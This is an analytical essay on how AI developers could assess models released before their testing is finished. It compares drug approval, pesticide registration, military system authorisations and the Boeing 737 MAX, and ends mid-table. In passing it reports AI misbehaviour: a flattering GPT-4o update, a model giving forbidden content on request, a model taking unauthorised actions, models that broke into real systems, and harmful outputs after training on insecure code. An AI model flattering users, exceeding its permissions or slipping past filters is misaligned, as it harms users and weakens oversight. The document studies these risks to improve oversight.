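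Consent is a more serious problem. In medicine, patients can usually discuss an uncertain drug with a doctor and decide whether to take it, and most of the harm from a bad decision falls on them. But women who took Makena could not consent for their children, and one study reported a higher cancer risk among people whose mothers had received the hormone it contains, though the FDA considered the data inconclusive.

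The worst dangers of a frontier model fall mainly on people who have never used it. A customer can accept the risk of a wrong answer, but cannot accept the risk of a biological attack on behalf of its victims. A warning to customers is therefore not enough for that kind of danger, and a developer needs either adequate evidence or adequate safeguards before release.

AI developers and drug companies are also missing different evidence. Accelerated approval mainly allows for uncertainty about whether a drug works. With an AI model, customers can soon tell whether it is useful to them, and the uncertainty that matters is about the harm it could do. So a drug company whose trial finds no clear difference between the groups has failed to prove its case and may lose the approval, while an AI developer can present the same inconclusive result as good news when the trial tests whether its model helps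 people make weapons.

A small or careless trial is more likely to miss a real effect, so it tends to hurt a drug company and help an AI developer. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A requirement that an AI developer complete a trial after release would therefore also have to specify how large an effect the trial must be able to rule out, and what happens if it cannot.

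Surrogate endpoints do apply to AI models. A model's score on virology questions is a surrogate for how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon, and nobody has established how well the score predicts that help. AI clearly helped novices in tests on a computer but did not clearly help them in the laboratory. Makena is a reason not to treat such a score as final, whether high or low, because the drug failed its second trial even on the measure used to approve it.

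A confirmatory trial of a drug can take years and still be useful because the drug stays the same. Makena was the same substance when the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023 as when it was approved in 2011. A frontier model may be changed or replaced before even a trial of a few months ends. The FDA agrees in advance to planned changes for some medical devices, but an ordinary confirmatory trial is designed for a fixed product. An AI developer would have to say at the start which later versions the result will apply to. Otherwise, a bad result could come too late to affect any model still on sale.

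Starting the trial before release matters as much for AI as for drugs. Researchers measuring how much a model helps people need a comparison group that does not use it, which is easy to arrange while the model is private. Once anyone can buy the model, people in that group may use it on their own, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. A smaller difference would make a drug look less effective, but in a risk assessment it would make the model look safer.

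Publishing bad results quickly works better for medicines than it would for dangerous models. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that doctors soon prescribed certain cancer drugs less after confirmatory trials failed, even though they could still have used them. Doctors and patients want to avoid a drug that does not work, but an attacker who reads that a model gives good advice on weapons has a reason to try it. Disclosure helps honest customers and outside critics, but addressing misuse also requires restrictions on the model.

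The last difference is that the FDA decides whether a drug goes on sale, whereas frontier developers in Europe and California need no such permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such approval should be seriously considered for frontier AI, but recommends several preparations before a regulator introduces it. Without a regulator, a developer can still adopt the published obligations, the progress reports and the expiry date, but it would have to enforce them on itself. Covis defended Makena after agreeing that the trial had failed, and an AI company would have a similar financial reason to keep selling a popular model.

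A regulator's authority to withdraw a product does not guarantee a fast withdrawal either. The FDA had the power to withdraw Makena and a clear result from an agreed trial, but it still needed 49 months. A developer moving at the pace Anthropic went from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 would release about 38 models in that time. Acting abruptly can cause disputes. In 2025, after several patients had died, the FDA demanded that the manufacturer of the gene therapy Elevidys stop shipments, without using its normal withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the agency allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk. The order against Fable 5 caused a similar dispute.

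The most useful change to the Makena process would have been to suspend sales while the company appealed. The FDA has reason to hesitate over this, because a suspension can harm patients who have no alternative. Suspending an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to justify, because customers usually have an alternative and can regain access quickly if the developer wins its appeal.

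## Pesticides and government computers: what happens to conditions after the permit is granted

The FDA knew that Makena had failed its second trial. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also lets companies sell some products, pesticides, before they finish the required studies, but for decades it had no reliable way to tell whether those studies had arrived. Federal agencies have a similar problem with their own computer systems, which they sometimes run with known security weaknesses on condition that someone fixes them. Their main response has been to set an end date for the permission.

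### Selling a pesticide while studies are missing

A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it in the United States. For an ordinary registration, it submits all the required data and the agency has to find that normal use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The EPA weighs economic and social benefits against the harm, so a registered product may still do some damage. A conditional registration lets the company start selling while some of the data are missing. The law allows this in three situations:

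- The product is identical or very similar to a registered one, and approving it would not significantly increase the risk.
- The company wants to sell a registered product for a new use, has supplied satisfactory data about that use, and would not significantly increase the risk.
- The product has a new active ingredient, and the EPA imposed the data requirement too recently for the company to have met it. The agency must also find that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest.

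The company then typically has one to four years to supply the data. The EPA can extend the deadline, waive the requirement or cancel the registration.

AI developers would often fail the pesticide law's test for new ingredients, which excuses a company only when the requirement is new. Developers mostly choose their own safety tests and know them long before a model is ready, so they could not claim that a requirement had come too late. They could fairly reply that nobody can test a model before it exists, and that a model may be only weeks old when it goes on sale. But under the pesticide law, a company that has long known about a study is supposed to finish it first.

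### What the auditors found

In 2010 an environmental group accused the EPA of overusing conditional registrations and losing track of the missing studies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) reports that the EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations (69%) as conditional. That figure was too high by an unknown amount, because the database did not let staff change a registration to unconditional after the company had supplied everything required. Staff had also used "conditional" for other things, such as a required change to a product's label. They would have had to go through the paper files to find the true number.

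The EPA also had no system for flagging late studies. It relied on 20 product managers, each responsible for about 800 registrations, who kept track with spreadsheets, reminders, handwritten notes and memory. If a manager retired, the successor might not know which studies were due.

Two cases show how long a gap could last. The EPA conditionally registered a product containing the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002 and asked for two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. It discovered during a routine review in 2012 that neither had arrived. The company registering the insecticide acetamiprid submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before the EPA granted the registration, but the agency discovered about ten years later that it had never reviewed the study. A deadline for the company would not have helped in the second case, so the regulator needs one too, especially a regulator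 as thinly staffed as the EU's AI Office.

The EPA defended its record with a review of 544 conditional registrations from 2004 to 2010, which concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this, partly because the agency could not find some of the supporting documents. Officials also told GAO that they could not recall a late study that had led them to cancel a registration. That could mean the original decisions were sound, as the EPA believed, but one would also expect it if nobody had read some of the studies.

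Of the 19 respondents from outside the pesticide industry who answered GAO's questions, 17 were concerned about late studies. Four of the five from the industry saw little risk to the public, since the EPA must judge a product acceptable before registering it, even conditionally. That argument is stronger for products that closely resemble older ones, which made up most of the conditional registrations, than for a new ingredient, where the missing study may be the only evidence about a particular kind of harm.

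GAO had found the same fault in 1986, and the EPA had replied that it was developing an automated system. GAO later recorded that the EPA had shown by June 2024, 38 years after that finding, that such a system was in place. By then the EPA had stopped using conditional registrations for new active ingredients.

### Flubendiamide: an agreement to withdraw

The EPA registered the insecticide flubendiamide in 2008 despite concerns about its effects on the environment. It required the makers, Bayer and Nichino, to conduct further studies and to agree in advance to give up the registrations if the agency later found those effects unacceptable.

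On January 29, 2016, the EPA told the companies it had made that finding because of harm to the aquatic food chain, particularly for fish. It gave them until February 5 to request cancellation, according to EPA's *Flubendiamide*. They refused. Bayer said it had a "fundamental disagreement" with the agency over the science and the process, and argued that the EPA was trying to bypass the procedure required by law, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Bayer Will Not Appeal EPA's Insecticide Ban*.

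The EPA then began formal cancellation, saying the companies had broken the terms of their registration. Its *Flubendiamide; Notice of Intent To Cancel Pesticide Registrations* (2016) argued that conditional registration is useful only if companies honour the conditions. Otherwise, it said, the agency could become more reluctant to grant such registrations, and society would lose the benefits of a flexible system.

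Administrative law judge Susan Biro ruled for the EPA. Bayer complained that she had excluded the scientific issues. Agri-Pulse's *EPA judge upholds pesticide registration cancellation* reports her view that the agency could have refused the application in 2008 on the data it already had, but instead "took a leap of faith" that benefited both companies. The EPA's Environmental Appeals Board cancelled all the registrations that summer, and Bayer gave up its legal options.

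The dispute took months, while the one over Makena took years, mainly because the question before the judge was different. Bayer had to explain why it had not done what it had agreed to do. That left much less to argue about than in the Makena case, where the manufacturer could dispute what its failed trial meant.

Bayer's objection still deserves some weight, because the EPA itself made the finding that triggered the agreement. If the EPA's science was wrong, the companies had given up their best chance to show it, though they had agreed to this voluntarily and received more than seven years of sales in return. Companies would have less reason and less excuse to resist such a clause if it named the evidence that would trigger it and someone other than the regulator checked that evidence.

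The clause also depended on the companies' cooperation. They had promised to request cancellation, and when they did not, the EPA had to start a legal procedure. Cancellation could not undo earlier sales either. The EPA said that crops already treated with flubendiamide, or that farmers might still treat with existing stocks, could be sold legally. Downloaded copies of an open-weight AI model are similar to those stocks, except that they never run out.

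### Permission to run a government computer

Before a US federal agency puts a computer system into operation, a named official must sign an authorisation to operate. The official reads an assessment of the system's security, compares the remaining risk with the agency's need for the system, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement is still in force, and the U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) repeats it for army information systems.

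Many systems still have weaknesses when somebody needs them, so the Defense Department created a temporary authorisation. *DoDI 8510.01* (2007) sets out the rules for this "interim authorisation to operate". The people running the system had to submit a list of its weaknesses and a plan for correcting each one. The plan had to be achievable before the authorisation expired and include the necessary resources. Each authorisation lasted at most 180 days, and consecutive ones could not total more than 360 days. If moderately serious weaknesses remained after 360 days, the authorising official would normally refuse authorisation, and the system had to stop until they were fixed.

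As an exception, the chief information officer of the military service or agency concerned could let a system continue operating, but only if the official responsible for it certified in writing that the system was critical to the mission. The chief information officer could not delegate this decision.

The 2007 rules also covered assessments that staff had shortened because of an urgent need. Even if the results were good, the system could receive only temporary permission, and if the agency expected to need the system for longer, the full assessment was supposed to start immediately. AI developers have rarely limited permission in this way when an assessment was incomplete. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro went on sale without a deadline for the missing information.

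Some officials apparently gave a system temporary permission just because they planned to improve it later, which the rules called an "abuse" of the temporary status. A version that was good enough to use should get full authorisation even if better versions were coming, and temporary permission should mean that the current version had weaknesses to fix. By that standard, Google's "preview" label would be useful to customers only if it came with a list of what was unfinished.

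A separate permission covered tests that needed real data or a live network, but it did not allow anyone to use the system for ordinary work. A developer that releases a model partly to learn how it behaves is testing the model and putting it to ordinary use at the same time.

### How the time limits changed

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* of 2014, as amended in 2016, replaced the interim authorisation with an "authorisation to operate with conditions". It applies when a system is too important to switch off but has high or very high risks that nobody can fix immediately. The chief information officer has to agree in writing. The current version, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), keeps this type of authorisation but leaves its definition to an internal website, which is open only to people with the right security certificate, according to the 2016 text. An older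 army training course, *Part S*, describes a stricter arrangement than any of these.

| Rules | First period | Longer use | If the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older army course | Up to 90 days | One extension of 90 days | The permission expires |
| Defense Department, 2007 | Up to 180 days | Up to 360 days in total | Normally refusal, unless the chief information officer makes an exception |
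| Defense Department, 2014 and 2016 | Review within 6 months | The chief information officer must agree again after one year | No maximum stated |
| Defense Department, 2022 | On the internal website | On the internal website | On the internal website |

The categories of weakness also changed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the published limits became longer, and then changed from end dates to review dates. Temporary permissions are probably under constant pressure of this kind, because the people who need the system are present when the deadline comes, usually without the people a breach would harm.

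STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2026) reproduces a Defense Department security checklist that still accepts an interim approval if it is up to date and the current approving official has signed it.

It is harder to establish how often officials enforce these limits than it was for pesticides, because the lists of weaknesses are internal and the public cannot count the overdue repairs or repeated extensions. The NISP Authorization Office, which authorises defence contractors' classified systems, states plainly in *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2018) that contractors may not keep operating a system after its authorisation expires. It asks them to apply for a new authorisation 90 days before the old one ends, and aims to decide within 30 days.

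### Continuous authorisation

Expiry dates have a drawback if the assessment is slow. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Defense Department, wrote that preparing the required documents had become more about compliance than performance, and that this caused significant delays and higher costs when the department deployed urgent systems. Software that changes every month could go through several versions while waiting for approval.

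Even a full authorisation normally lasts no more than three years under the 2016 rules, after which the whole process starts again. Continuous authorisation is meant to avoid this cycle. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, published *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* on the instructions of the White House budget office. The *cATO Playbook* (2023), published by Rise8, a company that promotes the method, dates the first continuous authorisation to an Air Force memorandum of April 18, 2018, for a software unit called Kessel Run.

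The official stops approving each version separately and approves the way the agency makes and watches the software. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), a system needs four things:

- an existing authorisation to operate;
- a certified set of automated tools that stops a new version if it fails a check or misses a threshold;
- controlled procedures for releasing new versions;
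- constant monitoring of the running system, with people ready to respond to attacks.

If the system meets these criteria, its developers can release updates without waiting for a new signature each time. The official still has to look at the results. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes NIST's 2018 framework, under which the official decides how often to review the risk instead of setting an end date for the permission.

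This change gives up some protection, because a system with no end date to stop it could keep running after a missed review. The Defense Department wrote in 2016 that monitoring "does not replace the security authorization requirement". The army's first criterion has the same effect, since somebody must have fully assessed a system before it can receive continuous authorisation.

Continuous authorisation suits the software around an AI model better than the model itself. An automated check could confirm every day that a misuse filter is running on every route people use to reach the model. Such a check might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' conversations. Automatically comparing a model with its previous version can also catch a decline in behaviour that the developer already measures, like the one that made OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But a newly trained model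 may have an ability that no existing check measures, and some important evidence, such as a trial with human novices, takes months to produce. A developer could use continuous authorisation for monthly changes to filters and tools and still have to do a separate assessment when it trains a more capable model.

### Four design choices for software that changes monthly

| | Conditional pesticide registration | Temporary authorisation to operate |
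|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts at the deadline | Sales continue | The permission ends, at least under the 2007 rules |
| List of outstanding work | Public since 2014 for new active ingredients | Internal, though officials responsible for connected systems can ask for the documents |
| Who accepts the risk | The EPA as an agency | A named official, and a chief information officer for the most serious cases |
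| Withdrawal | By legal procedure; flubendiamide's makers had also agreed to it in advance | The official can revoke permission at any time, and a refusal stops the system immediately |

Expiry by default is the better choice when the regulator or the developer's safety staff are overworked. If sales continue by default, a company benefits whenever nobody notices that it missed a deadline. If permission expires, the company has to make sure that somebody makes a decision. For software that changes monthly, the deadline has to apply to the unfinished work rather than to each version. Otherwise a developer with a 180-day limit could restart it every month by releasing a slightly different model. The Defense Department's limit on consecutive permissions prevented a similar trick. After expiry, the model could go back to a smaller group of users, or customers could return to the last version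 with a finished assessment, so they need not lose all access overnight.

Whether the list should be public depends on what is on it. After GAO's report, the EPA published a table of the studies it had required for conditionally registered ingredients, with their due dates, and said that companies had submitted the vast majority. Anyone could check whether a date had passed. The military has good reason to keep its lists internal, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker.

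An AI developer has both kinds of unfinished work. It can safely announce that a virology trial will end in August, but it should not publish instructions for a jailbreak it has not yet blocked. It could give the sensitive part to outside reviewers and a less detailed version to businesses that build the model into their own products. Those businesses are in much the same position as the operators of connected government systems. Under the 2016 rules, when staff fix a weakness, they update its entry rather than delete it, so later readers can see what was wrong. For a model with monthly versions, each entry would also have to list the versions it covers.

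Naming the person who accepts the risk takes little effort, and it would have helped at the EPA, where responsibility for hundreds of registrations could depend on one manager's memory. The signature also has to stay current, so a new safety executive should have to read the open items and accept them again. This matters at companies whose safety staff have been resigning. The person could approve a range of changes and sign again only when a monthly update goes outside it.

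Requiring someone to sign for a risk does less to discourage excessive risk-taking at an AI company than in government. A military official who accepts too much risk may lose a system that the official's own organisation depends on, whereas an AI executive who does so may increase sales while people outside the company bear the harm. Naming a decision-maker, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, lets outsiders know whom to question but does not remove the commercial incentive to accept too much risk.

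A withdrawal clause is most valuable if the developer agrees to it before it has customers to lose. The flubendiamide case suggests that the permission should end automatically when the named evidence appears, without the company having to request withdrawal. The clause also has to cover later versions of the model. Otherwise, if a trial of the March model ends badly in August, when the developer is selling the July model, the developer can reply that the tested model is no longer on sale. The simplest rule is that a bad result applies to every later version until the developer shows that it has removed the problem.

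## The Boeing 737 MAX: when a new version relies on an old assessment

Developers also use inherited assessments, which carry good results forward from one version to the next and examine only what changed. Aircraft manufacturers have done this for decades, and it has mostly worked very well. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after Boeing and its regulator had judged the plane largely by how it differed from an earlier version.

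### How American law certifies a changed aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design that meets its safety standards. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can usually apply for an amended certificate. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, Congressional Research Service, 2021).

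The changed-product rule determines which standards the new version must meet. Normally the latest standards apply to whatever the manufacturer changed and whatever the change affects. The manufacturer may use older standards if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, according to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations.

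Regulators adopted the rule in 2000 partly because small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original products. But the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that a manufacturer has to evaluate the change and its effects, not certify the entire product again. This is sensible, since retesting every door and seat would cost a lot and reveal little, but it works only if the manufacturer finds everything the change affects.

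The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth new model derived from it. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous generation, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report on the crashes by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA classed the MAX as a significant change, but Boeing still obtained exceptions, including one from the latest standard for warning the crew about faults. Boeing argued that a modern alerting system would be impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety.

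### How MCAS became more dangerous

The MAX had larger engines that used less fuel. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can make the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

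In the original design, MCAS would act only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS took its readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, points out that the sensing system was the same as on the previous 737 and that MCAS did not affect it. The rule therefore gave Boeing no reason to reassess it. But the sensor affected MCAS, because a false reading could now make MCAS push the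 nose down. The panel recommended that assessments also cover "areas affecting a change". An unchanged part can still need a new assessment if something more dangerous now depends on it.

Boeing also had a misleading precedent in a military refuelling tanker that already used a system called MCAS. The tanker's version had at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

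Boeing also inherited the assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, a figure that the panel traced to FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots know which fault is coming, and the panel found no studies supporting the figure. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. At that rate, a single activation would reach the original limit in just over two seconds and the new limit in about nine, so a slow response could do much more damage after the redesign. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing had cited this test repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA about it.

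On October 29, 2018, false sensor readings caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The FAA's (2021) review of the redesigned aircraft listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations as the first two safety issues.

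### What the regulator knew

In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because they worried that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The House committee concedes that this description was technically accurate, but the wording made MCAS seem less important than it was.

On March 30, 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Indonesian accident investigators, whom the committee quotes, later concluded that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its actions for those of Speed Trim.

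Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. This may be true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to include the wider range. Information about MCAS was also scattered across revisions of documents for the older 737, and different groups at the FAA received different pieces.

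The FAA had limited means of bringing together the information about MCAS. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. None of the certification's 88 "issue papers", which covered points that needed special attention, dealt specifically with MCAS. The panel believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control pilots use to raise the nose. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, also concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

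A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a range of experts, who consistently said that it would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid modern safety requirements. The engineer has a point about the crew alerts, which might have reduced the pilots' confusion. But an application for a new certificate could have contained the same mistake if Boeing had described MCAS in the same way and made the same assumption about reaction times.

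The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The trouble was in what the rule left out.

| Step | Why it looked small | What it did to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Larger engines | The rest of the design was largely a proven 737 | Made the nose more likely to pitch up |
| Adding MCAS | Boeing called it an addition to Speed Trim | Let software push the nose down without a pilot's command |
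| Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees | It was an update to a function already in the plans | Made a false activation much more powerful |
| Keeping the old sensor system | Nothing about it had changed | Let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS |

Boeing could compare each step with something the FAA had already approved or was reviewing, and each comparison showed a modest difference. Nobody was required to reassess the whole aircraft, including its crew, with all the differences combined.

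### What the law of 2020 changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. *Title 49—Transportation § 44704* now requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, and about any poor handling that they need software to correct. MCAS fits both descriptions. Manufacturers must also report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether a system has changed so much that it now counts as novel, and pilots' manuals must describe such systems.

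A company that knowingly breaks these disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the $12–15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing was making on each MAX. The act's ban on undue pressure may matter more in practice. According to Elias, it protects the company employees who certify aircraft for the FAA.

These measures would have made it much harder to overlook the redesign of MCAS. Reform of the changed-product rule has been slower. The panel had recommended presuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. More than seven years after the second crash, an advisory group was still working on definitions. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), submitted on July 8, recommends that manufacturers keep re-examining which areas a change affects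 as the design develops.

### Medical devices with planned changes

The FDA also has a scheme for medical devices that their makers expect to change often. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI-enabled device states which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve. The maker must also consider how the changes might affect one another. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release the planned changes without a new submission if they pass their tests. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in the same December 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval.

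In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms while detecting real emergencies at least as well as before. A retrained version that does both is covered by the plan. If the new version reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies, the maker has to keep the old one.

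If the maker then discovers that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it needs a new submission, even though the software has improved. Doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm, and the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for the forecast. A similar plan for MCAS could have allowed adjustments within the 0.6-degree limit at high speed. Raising the limit and extending the function to lower speeds would have fallen outside the plan, regardless of how Boeing described the change.

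The 2022 law also stops makers from using a device altered by a series of small, unreviewed changes as the starting point for the next device. Makers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes.

The monitoring software performs one task, and its maker can measure most of what matters about it. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, and no list of tests covers them all. Retraining it may also alter behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. Like continuous authorisation, a change plan therefore suits a misuse filter better than the model itself, because the developer can set a minimum blocking rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for the filter.

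### Small changes with broad effects

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said it had combined several changes, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have made the model more flattering. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

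As with the MAX, the changes looked acceptable separately but were not acceptable together. OpenAI tested the combined model but lacked the right test, so a rule requiring developers to reassess the whole model would not have been enough by itself.

Google reported a different kind of regression that spring. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated checks for content that broke the company's rules, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. Google attributed part of the decline to false positives but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced forbidden content when users explicitly asked for it. The new model was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Better instruction-following can therefore raise a model's benchmark scores and also make it less safe, much as greater persistence accompanied unauthorised actions in GPT-6.1 Astra.

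A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The code was still insecure, so inspecting it alone would not have revealed which training set was dangerous. The researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, and ordinary updates are unlikely to have such a large effect.

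### Which differences to measure

| Measure of difference | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A large increase in general ability | Changes in behaviour from a small update |
| General benchmark scores | Greater ability that may make misuse more dangerous | Flattery, dishonesty and disregard of limits |
| New tools, permissions or memory | More ways for an existing fault to cause harm | Changes in the model itself |
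| The same safety tests on both versions | A decline in behaviour that the tests cover | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |

A small increase in computing power does not show that a model's old safety results still hold, so it is a poor reason to skip behavioural tests. OpenAI's flattering update and the insecure-code experiment both changed the behaviour of models that had already finished their main training, which uses far more computing power than training on a few thousand additional examples. A large increase is still a good reason to repeat capability tests.

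Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. They are a reasonable check for new dangerous abilities, but a less honest model could still pass the EU's test for similar models if nobody had measured its honesty.

New tools and permissions affect a model's risk more than their technical simplicity suggests. Giving a model access to email may take little work, but a false belief that once produced a bad answer could now lead the model to send a damaging message. When Anthropic's models got internet access by mistake and broke into real systems, their weights were the same as before the mistake.

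A misuse filter reused on a new AI model is closely analogous to the unchanged sensor on the MAX. Suppose a developer tests the filter on a model that can give only vague help with weapons, then puts it on a model that can give detailed instructions. The filter may block the same share of requests as before, but each failure is now much more dangerous. The developer therefore has to reassess the filter for the new model, including whether the more capable model could help users get around it.

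Running the same safety tests on both versions is the most direct way to find a regression, if the developer compares the new model with the right earlier version. Suppose each version may score up to two percentage points worse than its predecessor and still count as similar. After six new versions, the model could be 12 points worse without ever failing the comparison. If the developer also compares every version with the last one it fully assessed, someone has to investigate once the total decline exceeds two points.

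The tests also need to be large enough. If two versions each refuse about 95% of harmful requests and the developer tests each with 500 separate prompts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two percentage points. As with trials on novices, the developer has to decide beforehand how large a change the test must be able to rule out.

Reusing an old assessment is most defensible when the evidence is slow to collect and unlikely to have changed. After a small update, a developer could reuse the results of a trial measuring how much the model helps novices in a laboratory, if quicker tests showed that the new version was no better at the relevant tasks. Results on honesty or obedience to limits are harder to reuse, because further training can change those behaviours without making the model more capable. The panel's presumption about aircraft suits these results. The developer would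 assume that retraining has affected all of the model's behaviour, and would test the finished version with its tools and filters in place.

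## How assessment time should relate to the time between releases

A developer that thoroughly tests every finished version may still be testing one when the next is ready for release. How often this happens depends on the time between releases (R) and the assessment time (L).

### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer releases a model every R weeks, people start using each model on its release day, and each assessment is complete L weeks later. Each model is the developer's newest for R weeks. If L is shorter than R, people use the newest model without a complete assessment for L of those weeks, which is a fraction L/R of the time. If L is equal to or longer than R, they use it without one for all R weeks, because the next model is released by the time the assessment is complete.

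The average number of assessments open at once is also L/R, but with no upper limit. This follows from Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The average number of people in a shop equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay. If ten people arrive every hour and each stays half an hour, the shop holds five on average. Here, 1/R assessments start each week and each stays open for L weeks.

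| | R = 8 weeks, L = 14 weeks | R = 8 weeks, L = 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time as the newest model before the assessment is complete | 100% | 37.5% |
| Average number of open assessments | 1.75 | 0.375 |
| What happens in each eight-week period | Two are open for six weeks, then one for two weeks | One is open for three weeks, then none for five |

When an assessment takes 14 weeks (L) and releases are eight weeks apart (R), each result arrives six weeks after the next model goes on sale and two weeks before the one after that. Cutting L to nine weeks would reduce the backlog to 1.125 assessments, but the newest model would still never have a complete assessment unless the developer brought L below R.

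If staff use a model for T weeks before its release, the share of its time as the newest public model that passes before the assessment is finished is (L − T)/R, limited to between 0 and 1, where L is the assessment time and R is the time between releases, both in weeks. A developer can lower this share by using the model internally for longer, but this moves the risk inside the company without removing it.

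Late results still matter to anyone who keeps using the older model, but many customers have switched to a newer one by then. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, showing that AI models had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. If this means that a model's use halves every six weeks from its release, an assessment that takes 14 weeks arrives after 80% of the model's total use (1 − 0.5^(14/6)), and one that takes three weeks arrives after 29%. Vercel's customers build software and may switch models faster than other people do.

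### Release intervals and testing times

The table lists significant releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out smaller models and GPT-4.1, and counts limited previews as releases.

| OpenAI | Days since previous | Anthropic | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
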